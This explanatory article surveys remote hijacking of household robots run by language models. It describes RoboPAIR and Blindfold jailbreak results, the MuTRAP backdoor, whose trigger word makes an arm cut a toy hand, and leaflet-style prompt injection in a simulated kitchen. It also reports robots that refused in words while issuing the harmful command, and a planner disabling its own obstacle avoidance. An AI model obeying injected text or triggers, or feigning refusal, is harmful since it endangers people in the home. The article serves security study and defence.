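# Remote hijacking of household robots controlled by language models

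## How language models control household robots, and what hijacking means

A household robot is a machine for use in a home that has sensors and motors and can move around. Robot vacuums are the most familiar example. Others mow lawns, serve as cameras on wheels or keep people company, and a very few have arms and hands for chores. Since about 2022, researchers and robot makers have been connecting such machines to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can turn a spoken or written request into a plan or program code. The owner can then ask for something in ordinary words instead of pressing a button. Many of these robots also stay connected to their maker's servers for updates, control through a phone app and sometimes the language model itself.

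That connection might allow remote hijacking, in which someone far away takes command of a household robot and uses it to hurt people or damage the home. Computer scientists were already studying this risk in 2009, when the robots concerned were mostly toys. Whether a robot can be hijacked depends a good deal on how orders travel through it, since the wrong person might be able to send an order through any point that accepts them.

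### One request, from microphone to motor

Suppose a robot with an arm is standing in a kitchen and its owner says, "Put the knife in the drawer." Speech recognition turns the sound into text, which goes to the planner, the part of the robot's software that breaks a request into steps the robot can carry out. Here the planner is an LLM. It also receives a list of the functions it may call (go to a place, find an object, grasp, open, release) and a description of the surroundings. That description comes from the cameras and from the world model, the robot's stored record of the rooms, objects and people around it. The planner then outputs a series of steps: find the knife, go to the counter, grasp the handle, go to the drawer, open it, put the knife in, close it.

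*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides the work after planning into translation, execution and feedback. Translation software matches each step to a call that the robot's hardware accepts. Software called the low-level controller then turns a step such as "move forward" into motor commands that drive the wheels and joints. Cameras and other sensors register the result, which goes back to the planner. If the knife slipped out of the gripper, the planner can order another try.

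SayCan, a system that Google researchers built in 2022, chooses from its list of functions by combining two estimates. The LLM estimates how likely each function is to be a useful next step. A second model, trained on robots' attempts at the same skills, estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each function from its current position. The system multiplies the two estimates, and the robot performs the function with the highest product. While the knife is still on the counter, "close the drawer" scores low on usefulness and "release the knife into the drawer" scores low on success, so the robot performs "go to the counter." Neither estimate measures whether the action is dangerous or whether the person asking is authorized to give the instruction.

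The danger of a command is hard to judge from its wording. Huang and colleagues note that moving forward is safe in an open room but can be catastrophic near a person. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a plan can make sense as language and still be unsafe as motion, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is therefore of limited help, since an order to extend the arm thirty centimetres contains nothing to refuse, even when a toddler is in front of the robot instead of an open drawer.

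### The app, the cloud and the person in the headset

Much of this chain can run outside the robot, a practice older than LLMs. *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Two Artificially Intelligent Humanoids on the Market*, by Williams, Kinzler and colleagues, examined two small humanoids, NAO and JD, whose makers suggested running heavy computation on a laptop or in the cloud and sending the resulting commands to the robot over the network. LLMs add a reason to do this, since the largest ones need far more computing power than a home robot carries.

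*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the robot system into four layers. The bottom layer contains the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system and the software that passes messages between components. The third handles perception and planning, and includes the LLM. The top layer is the cloud, which includes software updates, remote interfaces and data from fleets of robots.

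A phone app typically works through that top layer. The phone sends "start cleaning" to the maker's server, which passes the order to the robot, so the app still works when the owner is at the office. This also makes the server's login check very important, because the robot may have no other way to tell its owner's order from a stranger's.

Some household robots have a remote human operator. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The operator's movements replace the planner's steps. The channel and its operator are legitimate, but the channel is designed to let someone in another building move the robot's arms, so an intruder who took it over would have little need to fool a language model.

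A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, works without a list of functions and turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Given the request about the knife, a VLA takes in the sentence and a picture of the kitchen, outputs a small arm movement, and repeats this with each new picture until the knife is in the drawer. An LLM planner produces steps that a person can read, so an action filter (software that checks a planned action against safety rules before the robot performs it) can examine them. A VLA alone may produce no written plan, in which case the filter has to check the movements themselves. An LLM can also split the chore into steps and leave each one to a VLA.

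### What counts as a hijack

Hijacking a robot means making it act, against its owner's wishes, for someone who has no right to command it. This excludes malfunctions, such as a robot dropping a knife because a shadow looked like the drawer on its camera, and misuse by the owner, such as talking the robot into something reckless. It also excludes a stranger only watching through the robot's camera. That invades the family's privacy, but it becomes hijacking if the stranger steers the robot somewhere for a better view.

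Engineers traditionally treat safety, which concerns accidents, separately from security, which concerns attacks. Feng and colleagues argue that the two often overlap in robots, because an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same sensor failure and the same collision. A force limit installed to guard against accidents may therefore also stop an attack.

There are four main ways to hijack a robot of this kind, and they call for different repairs.

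A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that a model does what it was trained to refuse. For example, a stranger who has got into the owner's app account might ask the robot to barricade a bedroom door and, when the planner refuses, reword the request until it complies. Jailbreaking a robot is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot in one respect, because the robot must be able to run the model's output. Huang and colleagues report that jailbreaks designed for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak for robots, was built to overcome this difficulty. A jailbreak also requires that the attacker can already communicate with the robot.

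*Prompt injection* removes that requirement. The attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a sign or a document, and the model follows them. For example, an owner might ask the robot to sort the post, and one leaflet might contain a line telling it to unlock the back door. An LLM receives both the system's own instructions and input from users or the surroundings as text, and Ma and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of strict separation between them.

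A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model in advance and set off by a trigger. For example, a family might install a third-party planner that was given a backdoor during training. The planner works normally for months, until a particular mug appears on the table and the robot throws whatever it is holding. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to use that mug.

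*Conventional software takeover* does not have to involve the language model. The attacker exploits a flaw in the app, the cloud service or the robot's operating system. For example, a weak login check can let a stranger drive someone's vacuum to the top of the stairs and leave it there in the dark, where a person could trip over it. Security researchers have found similar flaws in real vacuums and companion robots. The most complete form of takeover is root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system. An attacker with root access to the computer that runs the low-level controller can send motor commands straight to the controller, even if the LLM reliably refuses harmful requests.

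Better-behaved language models help against jailbreaks and injections, but not against stolen passwords.

### How far away is "remote"?

*A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) was an early study of household robots as a security risk in their own right. It distinguished attackers on the internet from attackers within range of the robot's wireless signal, on the home network, or in line of sight.

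An attack over the internet is fully remote, since the attacker can be in another country and can try a thousand homes in an evening. An attack over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is less remote, because the attacker stays outside the house but must be within radio range, in the street or the flat next door, and can reach only one building at a time. Someone in the room who speaks to the robot or holds up a sign is not a remote attacker.

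Two cases are harder to classify, but both count as remote here because the attacker doesn't have to be in the home. The first is an attack over the home network. Williams and colleagues found that a device on the same network as NAO or JD could command the robot without proving that it had permission. An intruder who has broken into the family's computer from abroad has the same access. The second is an attack through content sent into the home, as when the leaflet comes by post or the robot reads aloud an email containing a hidden instruction.

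Attackers differ in how much they know about the system as well as in how far they are from it. Huang and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internal weights, and "black-box" when the attacker can only give it inputs and observe what it does. A "gray-box" attacker might know which LLM the robot uses and which functions it can call, but not the details of its motor controllers or hardware safety filters. They regard white-box attacks as the least practical and black-box attacks as the most common, though often weaker. A laboratory attack that needs the model's weights is therefore better evidence of the worst case than of what an outsider could do.

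### Three toys and a set of keys

In late 2008, Denning and colleagues at the University of Washington bought three consumer robots. The Rovio, a webcam on wheels for adults, cost about $350. The Spykee was a similar robot for children. The RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid with gripping hands, controlled by an infrared remote.

The two camera robots were poorly protected. An eavesdropper could obtain their login details and, if the owner had set the robot up for remote use, drive it from anywhere on the internet. But these robots could do little besides look around and push light things along the floor. The RoboSapien had hands but no internet connection. It could reach about 50 centimetres above the floor and pick up a set of keys, but it couldn't turn a doorknob, and the researchers tried and failed to have it light a match.

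The researchers then used two of the robots together. They steered the RoboSapien from a distance, using an infrared repeater placed in the room beforehand, to pick up the keys and hold them in front of the Rovio. The Rovio's camera took a picture clear enough, in principle, to copy the keys. Neither robot could have done this alone. This was a laboratory demonstration that needed a lot of preparation, and nobody cut a key, but it shows why judging one robot by itself can understate what an intruder could do.

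The paper ends with questions for designers about how mobile the robot is, what its motors and hands can affect, what it can communicate with, what can communicate with it, who else is in the home, and whether it will work in a kitchen with knives. The researchers observed that a robot can bring together things that people keep apart, such as embers in a fireplace and flammable drapes. They also noted that conventional good security practice would have prevented many of their attacks.

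### Five conditions for harm

Those questions also apply to robots with language models, and they lead to a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can access, what they want and what obstacles they face. A remote attacker can do physical harm through a household robot only if five things are all true.

1. **Access.** The attacker can reach the robot, or something that feeds it orders: the owner's account, the maker's cloud, the home network, or the documents and sounds the robot takes in.
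2. **Command.** The attacker can make the robot do particular things. Reading its battery level or crashing its app is access without command.
3. **Capability.** The robot's body can cause harm in the place where it is. A vacuum on an empty floor and a vacuum at the top of the stairs differ in this respect.
4. **Failed safeguards.** No independent safeguard stops the action. "Independent" means that the attacker's control of the main software does not switch it off. The clearest example is a hardware interlock, a physical or electrical safeguard that blocks a dangerous movement whatever the main software commands.
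5. **Intent.** Someone wants to do this, and wants it enough to do the work.

The attack fails if any one of these conditions is missing. The Rovio met the first two but, for most purposes, not the third. Even with a perfect jailbreak, an attacker abroad cannot use a strong humanoid to harm its household if no message from outside can reach the robot. A robot that meets the first four conditions can go years without being hijacked because nobody wants to attack that family.

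Evidence that one condition holds does not show that all five do. A news story about a hacked vacuum usually concerns access and perhaps command. A laboratory jailbreak concerns only command, because the researchers already have access. The probability of harm is the probability of access, times the probability of command given access, and so on for the remaining conditions. If each of the five probabilities were one in two (a number chosen only for illustration), the probability of harm would be about 3%.

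That arithmetic can understate the risk, though, because the conditions aren't independent. A determined attacker will put more effort into gaining access and will choose a home with a capable robot. Root access can also let the attacker command the robot and disable every software safeguard, so a single flaw that grants it may satisfy three of the five conditions.

Harm caused by a robot's inaction fits the fourth condition badly. Denning and colleagues pointed out that a robot can injure someone by failing to do an essential task, such as dispensing medicine or moving a person who can't move unaided. An interlock that blocks dangerous movements doesn't help when an attacker makes the robot stop, so another safeguard is needed, perhaps an alarm or a neighbour who looks in.

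### What is actually in people's homes

Nearly all household robots in late 2026 are cleaning robots. The market research firm IDC counted 8.9 million household cleaning robots shipped worldwide in the first quarter of the year (东方财富网, *IDC：第一季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货893.6万台 同比增长36.7%*, 2026) and 11.2 million in the second (박, *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, 2026). Of these roughly 20 million robots, about 14.4 million were vacuums. The category also includes robotic lawn mowers, which have blades. Five makers, Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova, accounted for three quarters of the vacuums shipped in the second quarter, so a flaw at one company could affect a great many homes.

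Roborock shipped 5.8 million household cleaning robots in 2025, a 17.7% share, according to IDC figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Roborock Ranked No. 1 Global Cleaning Robot Brand Last Year*. That implies all makers together shipped about 33 million that year. The number in use must be larger, because it includes robots from earlier years.

None of these counts separates robots that use an LLM from robots that don't. A vacuum can map a room and avoid a chair leg with conventional software. If it does have a language model, the model would most naturally be part of the voice assistant, choosing among functions such as "clean the kitchen" and "return to the dock". Companion robots use LLMs more, mainly for conversation, but most have little strength that an attacker could misuse. An attacker would therefore more plausibly hijack most robots now in homes through the account, the cloud or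 the operating system than through the language model. However, some vacuums can now do more than push objects. IDC (2025) noted that Roborock had released one with a robotic arm.

Humanoids, the robots for which the knife example is realistic, are still rare. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments at just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. That is about one humanoid for every 900 cleaning robots. Very few went to households. Entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments, service and guidance jobs for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehouses for 5%. That leaves at most 3%, or fewer than 700 robots, for all other uses, including homes, though the entertainment category may include some home robots.

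A second estimate allows for more humanoids in homes. Smart Analytics Global, whose figures GDN Online reported, counted about 19,100 humanoids in the same six months, and TechNode (2026) puts the industrial and commercial share at more than 70%. The remainder could be as many as 5,700, though some of those are presumably in research laboratories and schools. By either estimate, homes have far fewer humanoids than robot vacuums. That may soon change, as the year's humanoid total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to a later Counterpoint count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

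Humanoid robots for the home are at an early stage. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with operators controlling it at first. Its hands have touch sensing and force control, but according to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Figure, a Californian competitor, tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoids in 30 homes that were new to the robots, with tasks such as folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version of the model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Tesla's Optimus is further off. Elon Musk now aims to begin customer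 deliveries in late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and AI as the reasons for the delay.

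## Jailbreaks and planted triggers in the robot's language model

An attacker who can already send requests to a robot's planner still has to get past the model's refusals. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some of that training carries over to robots. When researchers asked a robot dog outright to walk into a person, it never did so in five tries, but it did so every time after they reworded the request.

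Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues ran that experiment at the University of Pennsylvania and published it in October 2024 as *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. Their attack, RoboPAIR, adapts PAIR, an earlier jailbreak for chatbots. PAIR uses one LLM to write requests and another to score the target's replies, and the scores guide the next attempt. It searches for harmful text, which is enough for an attack on a chatbot, but against robots it tended to produce tutorials and stories, or code that the robot couldn't run.

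RoboPAIR gives the attacking model a description of what the robot can do and adds another LLM that scores whether the robot could execute the reply. The search stops early only when a reply scores as both harmful and executable. Otherwise, it ends after ten rounds and keeps the best attempt.

### Seven tasks and 35 trials

The researchers tested three systems, with a different level of knowledge about each. The white-box case was Dolphins, an open driving model from Nvidia. They tested it with short traffic videos rather than a moving car, and asked for plans to hit a bus, a barrier or pedestrians, drive off a bridge, enter a construction zone, and ignore a stop sign or a red light. The gray-box case was the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot with GPT-4o as its planner. The black-box case was the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that apparently used GPT-3.5. The researchers could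 only talk to it through the company's phone app.

The Jackal and the Go2 were both asked to block an emergency exit, look for weapons, knock warehouse shelves onto someone, enter a forbidden zone, spy on people and collide with a person. In a seventh task, the Jackal had to find where a bomb would do the most damage, and the Go2 had to deliver one. Each way of asking was tried five times per task, or 35 times on each robot.

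| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| Repeated after a refusal, with less detail about the situation | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
| Fixed template written by hand | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| PAIR, the chatbot jailbreak | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

The results for the Go2 robot dog are the most relevant to household robots, because the Go2 was on sale and a trial counted as a success only if the dog physically did what the request asked. Trials on Dolphins counted as successes if the model produced a written plan.

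In a separate test without RoboPAIR, the researchers got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it. The planner's list of functions included one that controlled obstacle avoidance, so the language model could turn off a protection that an owner might reasonably rely on if the model went wrong. Obstacle avoidance on this robot therefore wasn't an independent safeguard in the sense the fourth condition for harm requires.

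Robey and colleagues shared a draft with Nvidia, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies before they published.

### How much 35 out of 35 proves

Five trials give only a rough estimate of how often a robot complies. If it complies with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is *p*⁵. A 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that would give such a result less than 2.5% of the time, and *p*⁵ falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 48%. So 5 out of 5 on a single task, such as blocking the exit, fits a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. For 35 out of 35, the lower limit is about 90%. Likewise, a robot that refused a direct request five times out of five might still comply with it up to 52% of the time.

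The trials probably weren't independent, either. All five direct requests that worked on Dolphins were for the same task, running the stop sign. If the five successes had been distributed at random among the 35 trials, the chance of all five being for one task would have been about 1 in 46,000. Some tasks evidently get past a model's refusals much more easily than others, so repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. Counting tasks instead of trials gives RoboPAIR 7 out of 7, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 59%. The researchers also chose the tasks, and nobody knows how well they represent what an attacker might ask for.

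The difference in success rate between asking directly and using the RoboPAIR jailbreak is much too large to be luck. On the Go2, direct requests succeeded 3 times in 35, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 23%. On the same assumptions, the lower limit for RoboPAIR is 90%.

### Why refusals learned from text don't transfer well

An attacker may not need RoboPAIR. On the Go2, the researchers let the robot refuse a harmful request and then asked again for the movements, leaving out most of the situation that made them harmful. This worked in 34 of 35 trials because the robot's refusals had depended on the description of harm.

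The Go2's planner could call 24 functions, such as walking, sitting down and taking a picture, and combinations of these were enough for all seven tasks. Delivering a package, for example, is dangerous only if the package contains a bomb. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are fundamentally unaligned even when nobody is trying to deceive them. That is slightly overstated, since the robots refused most direct requests, but the difficulty does lie in the robots' alignment.

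A chatbot's developers can collect thousands of requests for bomb-making instructions and train the model to refuse them all, because such instructions are dangerous almost regardless of who asks. A robot's developers can't train it to refuse all pouring, because the danger depends on where the liquid goes. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the university's robotics laboratory, RoboPAIR researcher George Pappas gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand, so the robot has to notice the hand. The robot also can't rely on a list of approved plans, because it makes up each plan for the room it is in. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes this as an open-ended safety problem.

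BadRobot, another attack from 2024, used role play and indirect wording, as many chatbot jailbreaks do. It also exploited models that refused in words but issued the harmful command anyway, so someone reading only the conversation would have thought the refusal had worked. POEX, from the same year, automatically searches for extra text that makes a model turn a harmful instruction into a plan the robot can run. The search requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker can then try the resulting text on other models.

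### Plans made of harmless steps

BadRobot and POEX still express a harmful idea in words that a filter could detect. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, tested an attack called Blindfold that avoids this. A language model on the attacker's own computer turns a harmful goal into a series of steps, disguises their purpose, and checks that the robot could carry them out. The target receives only the steps. Each one might appear in a normal chore, and the harm comes from their order and the objects involved.

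The researchers considered a robot in a factory or shopping mall that takes spoken or typed orders from anyone. They assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, gets one attempt, and has seen the surroundings beforehand. The last assumption is hard to meet in a private home, because a stranger would first have to find out what is in the kitchen and where.

Most of the testing took place in VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, with 187 harmful instructions and eight models. Each model had an added safeguard that checked both the request and the resulting plan. The researchers report the share of attacks that the planner accepted, which they call the attack success rate, and the share of accepted attacks that the robot then completed. An accepted attack may hurt nobody if the robot fails to carry it out, so multiplying the two rates gives a better measure of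 the danger. With GPT-4o as the planner, it accepted 27.4% of the plain instructions and the robot completed 26.4% of those, so about 7% ended in the intended harm. With Blindfold, the rates were 93.2% and 77.6%, which raised the total to about 72%.

Those products are approximate because the paper's figures don't entirely agree. In its main comparison, completion ranged from 60.3% to 74.5% across all eight models, but a later breakdown gives 77.6% for GPT-4o and 46.9% for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. Acceptance was above 80% for every model in the main comparison. BadRobot and POEX stayed below 55% on open models and below 40% on closed ones, but the test allowed only one attempt, and repeated trial and error can make such attacks stronger.

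Huang, Yang and colleagues also tested three defences that other researchers had designed for ordinary language models. Llama Guard, which screens inputs and outputs for harmful content, reduced acceptance on GPT-4o from 93.2% to 86.1%. SafeDecoding, which makes harmful wording less likely as the model generates text, reduced it to 88.7%. VeriSafe, the only one of the three that checks planned actions against formal rules, reduced it the most, to 76.5%. That is still a weak defence, but the ranking fits the idea that a safeguard should examine what the robot is about to do.

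Finally, the team tested 20 instructions on a real robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner. The planner accepted 18 and the arm carried out 12, a result consistent with a true rate between about 36% and 81%. In one case the arm closed its gripper on the hair of a toy that stood in for a person. The arm's built-in safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout, but a slow movement within the permitted angles can still reach someone's head. The researchers supplied the objects' positions so that poor vision wouldn't affect the results, whereas a robot in a cluttered home would have to find the objects itself.

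### A trigger word in the kitchen

A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training with each new request, while an attacker using a backdoor does most of the work before the robot reaches its owner. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that a Binghamton University team built for household robot planners. The team presented it at IROS, a robotics conference, in 2026.

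A common way to adapt a language model to a robot is to use a general-purpose LLM on someone else's server and add a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that accompanies each request and steers the model towards household tasks. The MuTRAP attack corrupts the soft prompt and leaves the large model unchanged. The attacker must supply the data used to train the soft prompt or get into the system that trains it. The finished robot still makes coffee when someone asks for coffee, but if the request also contains the trigger, an odd word that a family would be unlikely to say by chance, the planner produces the attacker's plan.

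The researchers tested the backdoor on seven open models, the oldest a version of GPT-2. When the request contained a trigger, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. This score gives partial credit for incomplete plans, such as one that fetched the knife but never used it, but that can't make much difference when the results are this high. Without a trigger, the models scored at least 99.4% on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared. The team also planted as many as 20 triggers in one model, and the least reliable scored 98.1%. In another test, two triggers each set off a different harmful plan.

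An owner would have trouble noticing any of this from the robot's everyday work. The researchers tested five of the models on six ordinary chores in VirtualHome. Average success ranged from 37% to 69% for the clean planners and from 45% to 71% for the corrupted ones. Success on individual chores rose in some cases and fell in others, sometimes by a lot, but the corrupted version of each model did slightly better on average than the clean one.

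For the physical demonstration, the team put a robot arm at a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand, and used the trigger word in a request to serve an apple. The arm put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. This showed that a real machine could carry out such a plan, but the percentages come from software tests. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, as saying that "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots." The headline makes the attack sound easier than it was, because an attacker would first have had to plant the backdoor.

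A remote attacker would therefore need access to the soft prompt before the robot went into service, and would later have to get the trigger into a request. This would be hard for a burglar but much easier for a dishonest supplier, whose soft prompt could go into every robot of a given model. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists other methods of attack, including poisoned examples in the model's instructions and a tampered component from an outside company. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the attacker is the supplier of the robot's controller and the trigger is a sequence of the robot's own actions, so nobody has to say anything to activate it.

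### A second model as judge

The Binghamton team also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a separate, trusted LLM examines each plan before the robot carries it out. A few bad steps can be hard to spot in a long plan made up mostly of good ones. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other things, and later serve coffee in that cup. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the home, then goes through the plan one step at a time and records how each step changes the state of the home. By the time the robot serves the coffee, the record should show that the cup contains bleach.

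To test it, the researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them, sometimes in a block and sometimes scattered among ordinary steps. They measured recall, the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. They also tried a much simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. With the three models that were best at spotting malicious plans, the simpler method won:

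| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

PROTEA caught about as many malicious plans with these judges but raised more false alarms. Looking at one step at a time made them too quick to flag harmless actions, such as approaching a bin or wastefully throwing away clean towels. Weaker judges did benefit from PROTEA. When given whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the malicious ones, and Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only about half. Removing irrelevant objects improved their recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and the full method improved it further.

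These results give some reason to be less pessimistic about refusals. Although GPT-4o-mini is not a large model, it caught 94% of the malicious plans when it had a description of the home and its only task was to look for such plans. A language model can take context into account, at least in text, if someone provides that context and asks the right question.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than the table suggests, because precision depends on how common malicious plans are. If, for illustration, one plan in 10,000 were malicious and a judge caught 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless plans, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Many owners would soon learn to dismiss them.

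The tests of PROTEA also give limited evidence that it would stop MuTRAP, though both came from the same laboratory. The team tested PROTEA on plans it had altered for the purpose, not on MuTRAP's output. The tests covered six kinds of harm: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important items, and poisoning or contamination. None of these includes cutting a person's hand, the act that made the backdoor famous. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest other directions, including a check for mismatches between a robot's words and its planned actions, and RoboGuard, which tests plans against formal safety rules.

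### Which models the researchers tested

None of these four studies tested a frontier model from 2026, so their percentages are poor estimates of how often a robot using one of the best models of late 2026 would comply. RoboPAIR's targets date from 2024 or earlier. Blindfold's closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MuTRAP used only open models, because the researchers couldn't run the attack on proprietary ones, and PROTEA's judges came out in 2025 or before.

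It isn't clear how better models would change the numbers. They may refuse more often, because a model that reasons better may be more likely to work out where a series of innocent steps is leading. But they may also do more damage when they don't refuse. Huang, Yang and colleagues found that once models had accepted a harmful plan, the closed ones completed it more often than the open ones did, and larger open models outdid smaller ones.

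In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), published this autumn, a planner without extra protection still failed on nearly every instruction in two safety benchmarks. It would help to run the same attacks on each new generation of models, and *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences on robots that combine language with vision.

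### Whose voice the robot hears

The main objection to all this work is that the person talking to a household robot is usually its owner. Owners rarely want their own robot to attack them, and a stranger already in the house could attack them without it. Robey and colleagues made a similar point about their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2, which required physical access. They said this requirement made an attack considerably harder, and neither robot could do harm without targeted requests and the right surroundings.

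The objection holds only as long as nobody outside the household can give orders, and an outsider with access to the owner's account can. The researchers gave the Go2 its spoken orders through a phone app. In the experiment the person with the phone was near the robot, but an app that goes through the maker's server works from any distance. An outsider could get in with a stolen password, through a flaw in the cloud service, or with a login that nobody cancelled after a separation. The planner would then treat the outsider's requests as the owner's, and the jailbreak would get the robot to carry out harmful ones.

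An intruder who can steer a vacuum or a camera on wheels with the app's manual controls gains little from jailbreaking its language model. A jailbreak is more useful on a robot with arms, because picking up a kettle by remote control is slow and awkward, while a planner can plan the whole movement from one sentence. Makers of these robots could remove much of the danger by limiting what an account can request from outside the house, since an owner at the office may want to start the cleaning but seldom needs the robot to handle a knife.

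## Prompt injection through what a robot reads, sees and hears

In a prompt injection, the owner asks for something ordinary, and the attacker's instruction reaches the planner along with everything else the robot reads, sees or hears while doing the job. Limiting what an account can request doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's instruction never goes through the account.

Suppose the owner asks a robot to clear the kitchen table, and a leaflet on the table contains a line addressed to robots. The description of the scene then lists two plates, a mug and a leaflet, including the leaflet's words. The planner receives this description in one long text with the maker's standing instructions, the list of functions and the owner's request. Headings may separate the request from the observations, but they are just more text. The planner continues the text in whatever way its training makes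 likely. Usually that means clearing the table, but nothing in the design prevents it from following the leaflet. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, has the same weakness even without a written description, because it can read the leaflet in the picture.

A jailbreak works through the wording of the request, whereas a prompt injection leaves the owner's request unchanged. The injected text may be an instruction that would be acceptable from the owner, such as putting a mug in the bin. The two attacks can overlap. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes a jailbreak delivered by injection, in which text on a wall or other surface makes a model take harmful actions it would otherwise refuse.

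### Two routes into a simulated kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026), Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested how often a household robot's planner would obey such text. They used a simulated kitchen and LLaMAR, an existing research system in which a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, divides the request into subtasks, chooses each robot's next action, and checks whether the subtasks are finished. In the main test, the robot had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge.

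The researchers injected text in two ways, both of which they call prompt injection. In the direct method, they added it to the owner's request, as an intruder might after breaking into the system that passes on orders. In the indirect method, they left the request unchanged and added the text to the robot's list of observations, as though the robot had read a notice in the kitchen.

The attacker had one of two goals. The destructive one was to break a mug and an egg. The other was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door, in that order. This didn't include switching the microwave on, so the danger would be to whoever used it next.

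The attack success rate in this study is the average share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed. These are the averages for the three styles of wording that the researchers tried with both goals:

| Attacker's goal | Through observations | Through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Break the mug and the egg | 63% | 57% |
| Put the knife in the microwave | 15% | 45% |

A notice worked about as well as a tampered order for getting the robot to break something, but much less well for getting it through four dependent steps. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because text in the task reaches the part of the system that plans ahead, while text in the observations reaches only the part that picks the next action. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test with two robots, the planning part picked up hostile subtasks from a notice in three of five runs.

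The knife result is also weaker than the paper's labels suggest. The researchers say the robot achieved the attacker's goal in 19 of the 30 knife runs. But the success rates imply that it completed a total of only nine of the attacker's steps across the 15 runs with a notice, and that at most one of those runs could have included all four steps. At most six of the 15 runs with a tampered task could have. The 19 must therefore include runs in which the robot did only part of the sequence, perhaps no more than picking up the knife.

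Wording mattered a good deal. A bare order to break things succeeded 50% of the time when it came through the task but only 20% when it came through the observations, so the model distinguished between the two to some extent. With more persuasive wording, the difference nearly disappeared. With one style of wording, the robot put no food away in ten runs and hardly ever did what the attacker asked either.

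Some of the damage outlasted the attack. In another chore, the robot had to put away the mug, a plate and a bowl. It broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before putting it away. With one style of wording, the robot then put away the plate and the bowl, but it could no longer finish the job because the mug was broken.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in a real kitchen. LLaMAR can't read text through a camera, so the researchers inserted the words directly and therefore call their results an upper bound. Each condition had only five runs, all in one simulated kitchen, with a small model from 2024 and no safety filter. The robot also failed its main chore in three of ten runs without any attack, so some failures that look like sabotage would have happened anyway.

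### When robots share a model call

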